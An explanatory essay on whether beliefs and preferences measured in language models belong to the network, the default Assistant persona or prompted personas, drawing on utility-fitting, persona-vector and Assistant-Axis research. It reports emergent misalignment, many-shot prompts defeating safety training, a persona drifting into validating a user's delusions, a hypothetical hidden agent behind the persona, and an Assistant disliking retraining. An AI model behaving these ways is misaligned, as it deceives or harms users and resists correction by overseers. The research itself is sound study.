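# Whose beliefs and preferences are measured in a language model: the network, the assistant character or the prompted persona

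## Identifying beliefs and preferences, and the candidates for who holds them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Researchers have begun to study these programs much as economists study people. They ask a model how likely something is, record what it chooses, and infer its beliefs and preferences from both. This gets difficult because the answers can change with the prompt. Suppose a doctor gives a model a patient's record and asks how likely it is that the patient has a certain heart condition. The model answers 70%. In a new conversation, the doctor gives it the same record and asks it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The model defers. The doctor then adds a line at the top telling the model to answer as a bold surgeon, and repeats both questions. The model now answers 90% and diagnoses the condition.

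The record and the software stay the same throughout. Whose belief was the 70%? If it was the software's, the software seems to acquire a second, incompatible belief as soon as someone adds a line of text. If it belonged to a character that the software plays, it is unclear which character was answering at the start, when nobody had requested one.

### How a network comes to speak as someone

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights. Given any stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is called a base model.

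Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this kind of prediction involves a good deal of psychology. In their example, a base model completes a story in which Linda wants a reference from her ex-colleague David and does not know that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. A persona is a character like Linda or David, with recognisable traits, views and aims, in whose voice the network produces text.

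A base model can serve as a crude assistant if someone writes a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after a few sample conversations, and lets the network fill in the Assistant's part. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that these replies are more often helpful and accurate and less often harmful. Afterwards the network answers as the Assistant unless someone asks for another persona. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people discuss although he is not real. Whether the comparison still holds after long post-training is an open question, including for Anthropic, whose own post-training of the Claude models has grown.

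A persona prompt instructs the network to answer as a particular person, and it can be as short as one sentence. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) preceded otherwise identical medical triage tasks with a sentence beginning "You are a", followed by a role such as a bold or a cautious emergency physician. Boldness had small effects, and their direction varied between models. In one large medical model, the cautious physician rated slightly more cases as urgent than the bold one did (72% against 69%), while in another model the bold physician rated more cases as urgent.

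In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) found much larger shifts in a simulated surgical department with seven model-run roles. They generated the reports and risk assessments for 20 patients once, reused them word for word, and changed only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy. Without a persona, the chair chose to operate at once in 57% of runs. An autocratic persona raised this to 93%, and an avoidant one lowered it to 2%. Those prompts included rules of conduct, such as requiring the autocratic chair to rule quickly, so some of the effect comes from following instructions. But prompts that described only temperament, without mentioning treatment or tests, still moved the figure up by 21 points and down by 42.

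### What a single choice leaves open

Identification means inferring an agent's beliefs and preferences from its reports and choices, under stated assumptions. The usual assumption is expected utility: the agent weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, write this as

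a(x) = argmax over a of Σ P(θ | x) · u(a, θ)

Here x is the evidence, θ is the true state of the world (ill or not ill), P is the agent's own probability, u is its utility, and the sum runs over the possible states. An observer sees only the resulting action, which depends on P and u together.

Suppose an agent can either treat a patient or not, and only mistakes carry a loss. Needless treatment has a loss of F, and a missed illness has a loss of M. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)F from treating and pM from not treating. The agent declines to treat when pM < (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p < F/(F + M).

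Suppose the agent declines to treat. It may think illness is unlikely. With p = 0.2 and F = M = 10, the expected loss is 8 from treating and 2 from not treating. Or it may think illness is likely but consider needless treatment worse than missed illness. With p = 0.7, F = 30 and M = 10, the expected loss is 9 from treating and 7 from not treating. Both explanations predict the same choice, so watching the agent decline a hundred more times on the same record would not show which is right.

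A report of the agent's belief, obtained separately from its choice, makes it possible to separate the belief from the preference. If the agent accurately reports a 0.7 probability of illness and refuses to treat, it considers needless treatment more than 7/3 times as bad as a missed illness. With many patients, one can estimate this ratio more precisely by finding the probability at which the agent starts treating. If it starts at 0.75, it considers needless treatment three times as bad as a missed illness.

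*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this procedure. The researchers gave models the three options of the opening case and let deferral have its own penalty. They collected probabilities and decisions separately, then searched for the penalties that made the decisions most likely, allowing for noise so that the model usually, but not always, takes the action with the lower expected penalty. This method recovers only the ratios between penalties, because multiplying every penalty and the noise by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices. The result is a revealed preference, one inferred from choices, and it can differ a lot from what the model states in words. When the researchers asked models directly for their penalties, the stated penalties matched between 24% and 58% of decisions, depending on the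 model. The recovered penalties matched 61% to 82%, though they had the advantage of being inferred from decisions.

When Yamin and colleagues added random errors of about 10% to the reported probabilities, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%, so random noise seems to matter little. The test does not rule out a systematic bias. For example, if models stated lower probabilities than the ones that guide their decisions, the recovered costs would be biased too. When the decision prompt included the model's own earlier probability, the models deferred less and the costs implied by their decisions changed considerably, so information about belief altered the apparent preference.

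The surgical simulation has the same ambiguity. An avoidant chair who operates at once in 2% of runs might simply have a strong preference for avoiding blame. Bai and colleagues also recorded whether the chair thought surgery was indicated at all, and this fell from 93% of rulings to 53%. "Indicated" is a judgment about both the patient's condition and what is worth doing, so the drop does not cleanly show whether the persona changed the chair's beliefs or its preferences.

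### Fitting a utility scale

When outcomes are certain, researchers can ask about them directly, without involving probabilities such as the chance of illness. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models descriptions of two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The prompt asked which state "you" would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks A is recorded as choosing each outcome 50% of the time, as if it were indifferent.

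Repeated answers to the same question vary, and the researchers used a Thurstonian model to turn the percentages into a scale. It treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ²; whichever option gets the higher draw wins that comparison. From this follows

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ²_x + σ²_y))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Let the parrot have mean 1 and the property rights mean 0, each with variance 0.5. The square root is then 1, Φ(1) is about 0.84, and the parrot should win 84 comparisons in 100. With variances of 2 the square root is 2, and the parrot wins only about 69, since Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

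In practice, researchers work backwards from the observed percentages to the means and variances, and one pair of options is not enough for that. The 84% would fit just as well if the means were 2 apart and both variances were 2. Comparisons with many other options narrow down the possibilities, and a program searches for the values that best reproduce all the percentages at once. The zero point and unit of the scale remain arbitrary. The quality of the fit is informative, because no arrangement of options along one line can reproduce the choices of a model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues take a good fit as evidence of coherent preferences, but what they conclude from it about the network is disputed.

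*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) queries a model ten times on each of the 10,296 possible pairs of 144 scenarios, and summarises the 102,960 responses with a single utility scale. Neither the number of queries nor the scale establishes what "you" refers to in such questions.

### Three quantities called confidence

Measuring beliefs is complicated because "confidence" can mean at least three measurable things. The doctor in the opening case obtained elicited confidence, a probability the model stated in its answer ("70%"). The doctor could also have asked whether the patient has the condition and read off the probability that the network assigned to the token "yes". Or the doctor could have asked the question twenty times, sampling a new answer each time, and counted how often the answers agreed. If the answer is a single token sampled from the network's own distribution, the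 agreement rate will be close to the token probability. The two can differ when the model reasons at length before answering, or when one answer can be worded in many ways. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) classifies the field's methods in a similar way.

These quantities can differ widely. In tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the average token probability on the same items. Researchers also disagree about which measure to prefer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probability, and others that favour agreement between samples. It finds that the ranking can depend on the method of measurement even when the answers are identical.

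Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that a model's stated confidence can conflict with its choices. They asked five models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 and also offered them a wager on the same questions, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. With probability p of being right, answering is worth p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p exceeds two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should answer. But the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated 90 or higher. Either the stated confidence was not the belief that guided the choice, or the models were not choosing to maximize points, and the wager alone is not enough to determine which. The models were small members of the Qwen2.5 family, so the rate is weak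 evidence about today's strongest systems, but the same ambiguity would arise with any model.

### Who might hold the beliefs and preferences

The bearer of a belief or preference is the entity to which one correctly attributes it. In the case of the 70%, the candidates are these:

- The network, meaning the trained weights, which are identical in every conversation.
- The Assistant, the persona that answers when nobody has asked for another.
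- The prompted persona, so that the Assistant holds the 70% and the bold surgeon holds the 90%.
- The virtual instance, meaning the network as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware carries it out.
- The hardware that happens to be running the network.
- Nothing at all, because the question produces its answer on the spot and no attitude existed beforehand.

Hardware is the weakest candidate, since a provider can move a conversation between machines without changing the replies. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) includes it in a list of options taken from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation. He credits them with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Experimenters also worry about the last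 candidate on the list. In their work on elicited beliefs, Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a stated probability might be a piece of text unconnected to anything else the model does, and they designed tests for this possibility.

Who holds the beliefs and preferences matters to the calculations because the method assumes that all the data come from one agent. The expected-utility formula contains one probability function, P, and one utility function, u. Yet the reports and the choices usually come from different conversations, because experiments with people show that asking for a belief can influence the choice that follows, and a fresh conversation avoids this. Yamin and colleagues connect the conversations by assuming that a rational agent acts on the same belief about a fact in every task. If the network is the agent, the data can be pooled safely. If each conversation has its own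 agent, the 70% and the deferral belong to two agents that share weights and a patient record. A reader's comment on the Substack blog pauldfr objects more generally that it is misguided to look for a single set of beliefs and desires for a whole model, since each conversation roughly corresponds to a separate agent.

In the opening case, suppose that a false diagnosis and a missed illness each carry a loss of 1, and deferral a loss of 0.2. At a probability of 70%, diagnosing has an expected loss of 0.3, so deferring is better, but at 90% the expected loss falls to 0.1 and diagnosing is better. One set of losses and two beliefs therefore explain all the answers. A researcher who assumes a single agent will ask for the probability only once, without the line about the surgeon, and use 70% for both decisions. She will infer from the deferral that deferring has a loss below 0.3, and from the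 surgeon's diagnosis that it has a loss above 0.3. She will then report that the model is inconsistent, or that the surgeon prompt changed its preferences, when in this example only the probability changed.

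## The view that the network holds them

The simplest answer is that both the 70% and the 90% belong to the network. It computed both with the same weights, and it learned in training whatever the surgeon knows about heart disease.

Developers who want a model to choose differently usually change its weights. Mazeika and colleagues tried this after fitting their utility scales. They gave a large model census-based profiles of American citizens and had six of these simulated citizens vote on which of two outcomes was better in each question. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the votes. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions that were not used in training. A change to the weights also carries over into every later conversation, so it seems natural to say that the preferences are stored there.

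However, the other views also predict that retraining would change the preferences, because the Assistant and the surgeon depend on the weights too. Their preferences would change even if the network had none of its own. Supporting the network view requires evidence that a single set of preferences underlies the answers.

### Orderly choices among 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence of this kind is the main experiment by Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on those whose ranking was still in doubt. They asked each question 20 times, ten with each outcome listed first.

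They first checked whether the models had clear preferences. On the average pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured one outcome in 90.3% of its answers. A simulated chooser that answered at random scored 58.7%, because 20 coin flips rarely split exactly ten to ten. Next they looked for cycles, the circular preferences that no utility scale can reproduce. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Finally, they used the fitted utility scale to predict the winner in pairs left out of the fit. Its predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for the random chooser.

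Larger models did better on each of these tests. The accuracy of the fitted scale correlated with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects (r = 0.76). More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. For example, if $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. The average error on such gambles fell as exam scores rose (r = −0.87). The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

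Besides studying the models' answers, the researchers looked inside the networks. They fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to predict the utility of an outcome from its description. The probe predicted choices little better than chance in the smallest of three Llama models, but almost as accurately as the utility scale itself in the largest, which has 70 billion weights.

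Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs" and that these are more than biases copied from training data. They found that the preference scales of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the reason. If so, the preferences would already exist in the base model, before post-training creates a default Assistant. But the models they list are all chat models, so similar post-training could also explain the likeness. Testing base models would help to separate the two explanations.

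In an early online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested another explanation for the trend with size. Even small networks may portray an assistant with preferences, but so badly that the measurements are mostly noise, while larger networks portray the same character more accurately. The probes don't rule this out. A network continuing the story about Linda and David also has to represent what David wants, and a probe that recovered this would have found David's preference rather than the network's own.

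### What happens outside the default persona

The researchers tested whether the wording of the question mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed capitals and punctuation, rephrased the request, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated software work. In both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. As the software text grew longer, the utilities of seven sampled outcomes in GPT-4o-mini drifted with slopes of no more than 0.07, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

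These are good controls for wording, but the default persona answered in all of them. Another early reader objected that the results might therefore show only how a model answers in its default persona, when the prompt contains little except the question. It might answer differently as another character or after a long discussion with a user. The paper's first author replied that persona prompts do change the values, as one would expect, and that the values are stable within the default persona.

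Changing one sentence of the prompt can produce a nearly unrelated set of preferences, with no retraining. In an appendix to the paper, Mazeika and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question and fitted a separate scale for each politician. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13, which means that one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

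Even without a persona prompt, it is unclear whom the model is answering for. The researchers report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and call this selfish. A reader who ran a smaller version of this experiment on GPT-4o-mini found that the model valued extra years of healthy life most when they went to "you", less when the prompt added that "you" are an AI assistant, and least when they went to an AI assistant described in the third person. So the model did not simply treat "you" as a name for itself, and the apparent selfishness may be the ordinary human preference for one's own health.

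The same reader questioned the most widely quoted result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The original questions asked which of two pieces of news the model would prefer, for instance that some number of people in one country had recovered from a terminal illness. When the reader rewrote them to state that the people in the other option would die, the gaps between nationalities became much smaller. The first author replied that the original wording was meant to compare states of the world, but agreed that the models contain no single utility function. He added that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. The ranking of outcomes may well be a stable feature of the default persona, but these replies make it hard to treat the exact distances between outcomes as a property of the network.

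### One agent behind every persona

A network with such changeable answers could still be a single agent if it is only acting. A popular image shows the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing the Assistant as a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own aims and plays every persona to further them. Sanders and Trump are two more masks, and the low correlation between them is unsurprising because the network is playing two different roles.

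If there is a hidden agent, its preferences should sometimes affect what the personas choose. Suppose that staying in character is worth 10 points to the agent, and that it prefers outcome A to B by 1 point. When the character clearly prefers B, the agent will choose B, because breaking character would lose it 10 points to gain 1. When the character is indifferent, the agent can choose A without breaking character. It should therefore favour A in close decisions under every persona. It should also break character if A becomes more than 10 points better than B.

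A tilt shared across personas would not be enough on its own to show a hidden agent. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since averaging the two orders makes the utility scales fit better. This habit affects only the close decisions where a hidden preference should show, and it may well persist under other personas, but it isn't evidence that the model prefers either outcome. Evidence for a hidden agent would have to show a tilt towards the same outcomes, however the prompt labels them.

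One reason to take this possibility seriously is that neural networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour without portraying a character. They have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games, through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. Longer post-training gives a network more opportunity to acquire such behaviour. Marks and colleagues discuss this argument but counter that a network can already simulate people with all kinds of aims when post-training begins, and that adapting one of those characters is probably easier than building a new agent from nothing. They add that a network dropping its character to pursue alien goals does not seem to fit experience so far.

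They also describe an intermediate case, in which a developer trains a model to keep users engaged. The network might learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and, if so, switch to a different persona. The switching would help keep the user engaged even if none of the personas cared about doing so. Keeping the user engaged would then be a goal of the network itself, although the mechanism behind it could be very simple.

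### A rule from contexts to preferences

A weaker version of the network view does without the hidden agent. It credits the network with a rule that assigns a utility function u to every context c:

c ↦ u_c

The rule gives the scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted in their main experiment when there is no persona prompt, and a different one when the prompt begins with "You are Joe Biden". Training a model on the citizens' votes changes the rule. This version of the view fits all the results above, including those for the politicians, and doesn't require the network to have secret aims.

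Chalmers argues that the model is the wrong candidate for holding beliefs and preferences, for three reasons that Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out in *Where is the Mind?*. First, a model is an abstract mathematical function, which could exist on paper without anyone ever running it. Second, it doesn't change over time, whereas the thing a user talks to changes during a conversation. Third, even a running model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. Goldstein and Lederman agree with the third reason. They start from the idea that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough.

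The first objection has a fairly easy answer, since the networks that researchers test are running on real machines. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers, as one possibility, that a language model's "I" refers to all the running instances of the model. A defender of the network view can accept this and treat the network as a scattered physical thing, like a company with many branches. She need not choose a single machine, which would be a poor choice anyway because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, one machine can process many conversations at once.

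The second objection is harder to answer. A running network does change as it reads, because it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links from earlier tokens to the prediction at the 101st. But these results belong to one conversation. If one doctor tells the model that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and another doctor tells it in a separate conversation that the same patient is not, the model will rely in each conversation on what that doctor said. It is unclear what the network as a whole would believe about the patient. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* also considers combining the weights with the stored state of one conversation. That would settle what is believed in each case, but the belief would belong to the combination rather than to the network.

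This objection applies less to preferences than to beliefs. People's basic values rarely change in an hour of conversation, so it would not be odd for an agent's values to stay fixed while its information changes. Unchanging weights could hold such preferences, provided that some preferences are the same in every context.

The obvious reply to the third objection is that one agent can have preferences that depend on context. Someone who chooses an umbrella when it rains and sunglasses when it is sunny is still one person. In the expected-utility formula, the person's utility function, u, stays the same, and the weather changes the probabilities, P.

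Some of the differences between personas could have a similar explanation. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their questions leave each model to assume its own starting point. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might place little value on news of a cure. Likewise, Sanders and Trump presumably disagree about what a national carbon tax would do, as well as whether the results would be good. But factual disagreements probably do not account for the whole difference between the two scales.

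The defender could instead say that the network has one constant preference, to answer as the character in the prompt would, and that the prompt changes only the network's belief about who that character is. The network would then be a single agent, but its preference would be about portraying a character accurately, not about carbon taxes or saving lives. The utility scale for the 500 outcomes would show what the network believes the default character prefers, and the network itself might be indifferent to every outcome.

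### Does a rule of this kind amount to having preferences?

One can always describe the network as a single agent if the description is flexible enough. Let U(a, c) be 1 when a is the answer that the network gives in context c, and 0 for every other answer. The network then maximizes U in every context. A pocket calculator also maximizes U if one defines U from the calculator's answers. U cannot predict the network's answer in a new context, because one has to observe that answer before one can define U there. On Goldstein and Lederman's approach, U would give no reason to attribute desires to the network.

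The rule c ↦ u_c can do better than this if it is reasonably simple. Someone who knows Sanders's politics can predict much of what the network will choose when asked to be Sanders. But they do so by attributing preferences to Sanders, or at least to the persona of that name, and don't need to attribute any further preference to the network.

Human preferences vary with context too, but a person's preferences in one context often take account of those in others. Someone who expects to get drunk at a party may hand over his car keys beforehand because he knows he will want to drive home. The rule, by contrast, gives one utility function for the Sanders prompt and another for the Trump prompt, and does not indicate which matters more or which prompt the network would rather receive.

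If the network has only a rule that maps contexts to preferences, then it is disposed to produce agents with preferences, and the preferences in the ordinary sense belong to those agents. A genome has a similar relation to a person's tastes. Identical twins who grow up in different countries may come to like very different breakfasts, and although their shared genes help explain how each twin developed those tastes, the tastes belong to the twins.

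One experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes close to testing whether preferences extend across contexts. They described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model valued those futures. More capable models tended to give lower utilities to reversals of their stronger preferences. This resembles the man with the car keys, who cares about what he will want in other circumstances. But the models in the politician experiment still answered as the politicians, even though a persona prompt can reverse many preferences at once. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

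A believer in the hidden agent could reply that playing Trump leaves the agent's real preferences untouched, so the agent has no reason to resist. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the reversal experiment probably measured another performance, since the default persona gave those answers. To support the stronger version of the network view, researchers would need to find preferences that keep influencing choices when the persona changes.

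## The view that the default assistant character holds them

If a set of preferences changes whenever the persona changes, it may belong to the persona. The doctor in the opening case asked for no particular character at first, but the replies still read as if they came from a courteous, well-informed adviser who defers when the evidence is thin. On this view, the 70% and the deferral belong to that character, the Assistant. The network only computes what the Assistant would answer, much as a novelist works out what a character would say without having to share the character's opinions.

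### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out the most detailed version of this view in February 2026 and named it the persona selection model. Their account begins with pre-training on text prediction, in which a network learns to portray real people, AI systems and fictional characters like Linda and David. It also learns what kinds of character might be speaking in a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", including helpful, rude and manipulative ones.

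Post-training then supplies evidence about this speaker. Each training example pairs an input x with a response y. Characters who would probably have answered x with y become likelier candidates for the Assistant, and the others become less likely. For a candidate character h, Bayes' rule expresses this as

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

where ∝ means that one still has to scale the results so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

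Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a 98% probability to an honest programmer and 2% to a malicious one. The honest programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and the malicious one in 50%. Training on one program with a hole gives the honest programmer a weight of 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 and the malicious one a weight of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, making them about equally likely. A second such program raises the probability of the malicious programmer to 98%. But if the user had asked for a security hole, perhaps for a class on hacking, both programmers would have supplied it, and the example would hardly change the probabilities.

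Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows it further. Dozens of exchanges in a prompt in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why such prompts can defeat safety training. They also accept that post-training can give the Assistant new skills. For example, no one in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for operating software tools, so the network has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it.

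On this view, one should predict a model's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to a network, but they think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to David or Linda. These attributions also lead to new predictions. For example, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, it will probably also dislike the prospect of being retrained to answer them.

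Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. At one extreme, the network is a hidden agent with its own goals that plays every character, including the Assistant. At the other, the network runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. They are unsure where current models fall between these extremes.

One of their examples shows how a system could mislead people without any character intending to. Suppose a developer trains a network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray an Assistant who knows about the Olympics and lies. Or it might usually portray Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob answers and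 he sincerely doesn't know. A researcher who asked the second kind of network for probabilities about the Olympics would record Bob's ignorance as the Assistant's.

### Bad code and bad character

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they named emergent misalignment, which fits this account well (*Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes and then asked it about unrelated subjects. The model expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice. According to Beckmann and Butlin, it gave such answers to 50% of the evaluation questions, compared with 0% for models trained on secure code.

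Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely than most people to wish others harm. The persona selection model therefore predicts that training on code with security holes will make the Assistant more malicious in general, even though the code doesn't mention violence. It also predicts that the effect should disappear when the user asks for insecure code, as in the hacking class. Later experiments confirmed that essentially the same code no longer produced a broadly malicious model when the training prompts requested it. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

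A defender of the network view can correctly reply that training changed how the network maps contexts to preferences. But that mapping alone gives no reason to expect a change in coding habits to affect opinions about violence, while the idea of a character does.

It is less clear whose preferences the retrained model expresses. Marks and colleagues hold that retraining changes how the network represents the Assistant, so the Assistant's own preferences have changed. Beckmann and Butlin treat the "evil" persona as a second character. They point out that training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports changed models' activations in very similar directions, which suggests that both led to a character the network could already portray. If they are right, the training replaced the Assistant with another character instead of changing the Assistant's preferences.

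### Traits inside the network

Other researchers have looked for these characters in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues prompted two small chat models to display a trait and then to suppress it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a direction called the trait's persona vector. They did this for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, and later for four more traits, including humour and apathy.

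The researchers tested the vectors by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Adding a persona vector brought out the corresponding trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. The vectors also tracked personality changes caused by prompts and further training.

Beckmann and Butlin explain how training on insecure code could affect answers on every subject. Some training methods can in effect add a constant vector b to the activations, whatever the topic. If b = αv, where v is the persona vector for evil, the training is equivalent to steering along v by the amount α. They infer that the network must already have been able to produce malicious answers about medicine and politics, since examples of insecure code could hardly have taught it to do so.

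Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the internal feature in GPT-4o that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. This supports the claim that post-training reuses characters from pre-training. However, finding a direction for a trait doesn't show whether the character or the network has that trait, and such directions could also be described as controls on the network's own personality.

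### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the default character. They asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they used five prompts and 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses. They discarded responses in which the model did not play the role and averaged the activations of the rest, which gave each role a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

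Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The first and most important direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The researchers calculated the directions from the requested roles alone, then added the default character. It lay 3% of the way in from the end of the first direction, but well away from either end of the next nine.

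They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default character minus the average activation across the roles. To test what the axis controls, they chose professional roles that the models normally played while still identifying as an AI. When they asked Qwen to be an economist and then asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

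This complicates the case of the bold surgeon, because a persona prompt does not guarantee that a different persona answers. If the network treats "surgeon" as it normally treats "economist", the Assistant may still be answering in a surgeon's manner. The 90% might then be the Assistant's second opinion, or its guess at what a bold surgeon would think.

The axis also seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained models and used it to steer base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". With steering, the completions described therapists, consultants and other helpers more often and a religious purpose less often. So post-training appears to have built the Assistant partly from the kinds of helpful people the network could already portray.

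### How firmly the network stays in character

If the default character changes during a conversation, it may be a poor candidate for holding lasting preferences. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations in each of four areas, each lasting up to 15 turns. The three models being tested all stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing. They moved far towards the other end in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever of three models played the user.

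In one philosophical conversation, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was aware. As the user insisted, it drifted away from the Assistant character and eventually told the user, whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." This drift can therefore affect apparent beliefs as well as tone.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next response was to the Assistant. Models stayed near the Assistant when users requested checklists or technical explanations, but moved away when users made emotional disclosures or demanded descriptions of inner experience. A researcher who questions a model at length about its own feelings may therefore no longer be talking to the Assistant.

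The further a role prompt moved a model from the Assistant, the more often the model gave harmful answers to the next question (r = 0.39 to 0.52). But the demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the Assistant. The axis can show that a model has moved away from the Assistant character, but not which character it has adopted.

Lu and colleagues could prevent much of this by giving the activations a floor. With h for the activations, v for the Assistant Axis at length 1 and τ for the floor, the rule is

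h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie along the axis. If it is 3 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v to raise the value to 5. It leaves values above the floor unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that request a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

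A defender of this view can accept that the network sometimes stops portraying the Assistant, because a lapse in the portrayal doesn't change the character, just as an actor who forgets his lines doesn't change Hamlet. The view would then cover only the attitudes that models express while they stay near the default, as they probably do in short, practical tasks. A utility scale measured with such tasks would give little indication of what the same model would choose after an hour of emotional conversation. The evidence for drift is also limited, because the users were simulated and none of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

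### Does an empty prompt select the helpful assistant?

Experimenters often assume that they are measuring the Assistant when they leave out a persona prompt. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, checked this assumption in Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, such as a maths problem or a request for a story, and fitted a utility scale to its choices using the approach of Mazeika and colleagues. They then repeated the measurement on 200 tasks with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." at the start. The two sets of utilities had a correlation of 0.975.

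For comparison, the utilities of six other personas correlated with the default's at between about −0.15 and 0.45. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Gilg and colleagues selected most of those personas for being different and gave them paragraph-long descriptions that often named the kinds of task they liked. Still, the comparison shows that the model's choices respond to persona prompts.

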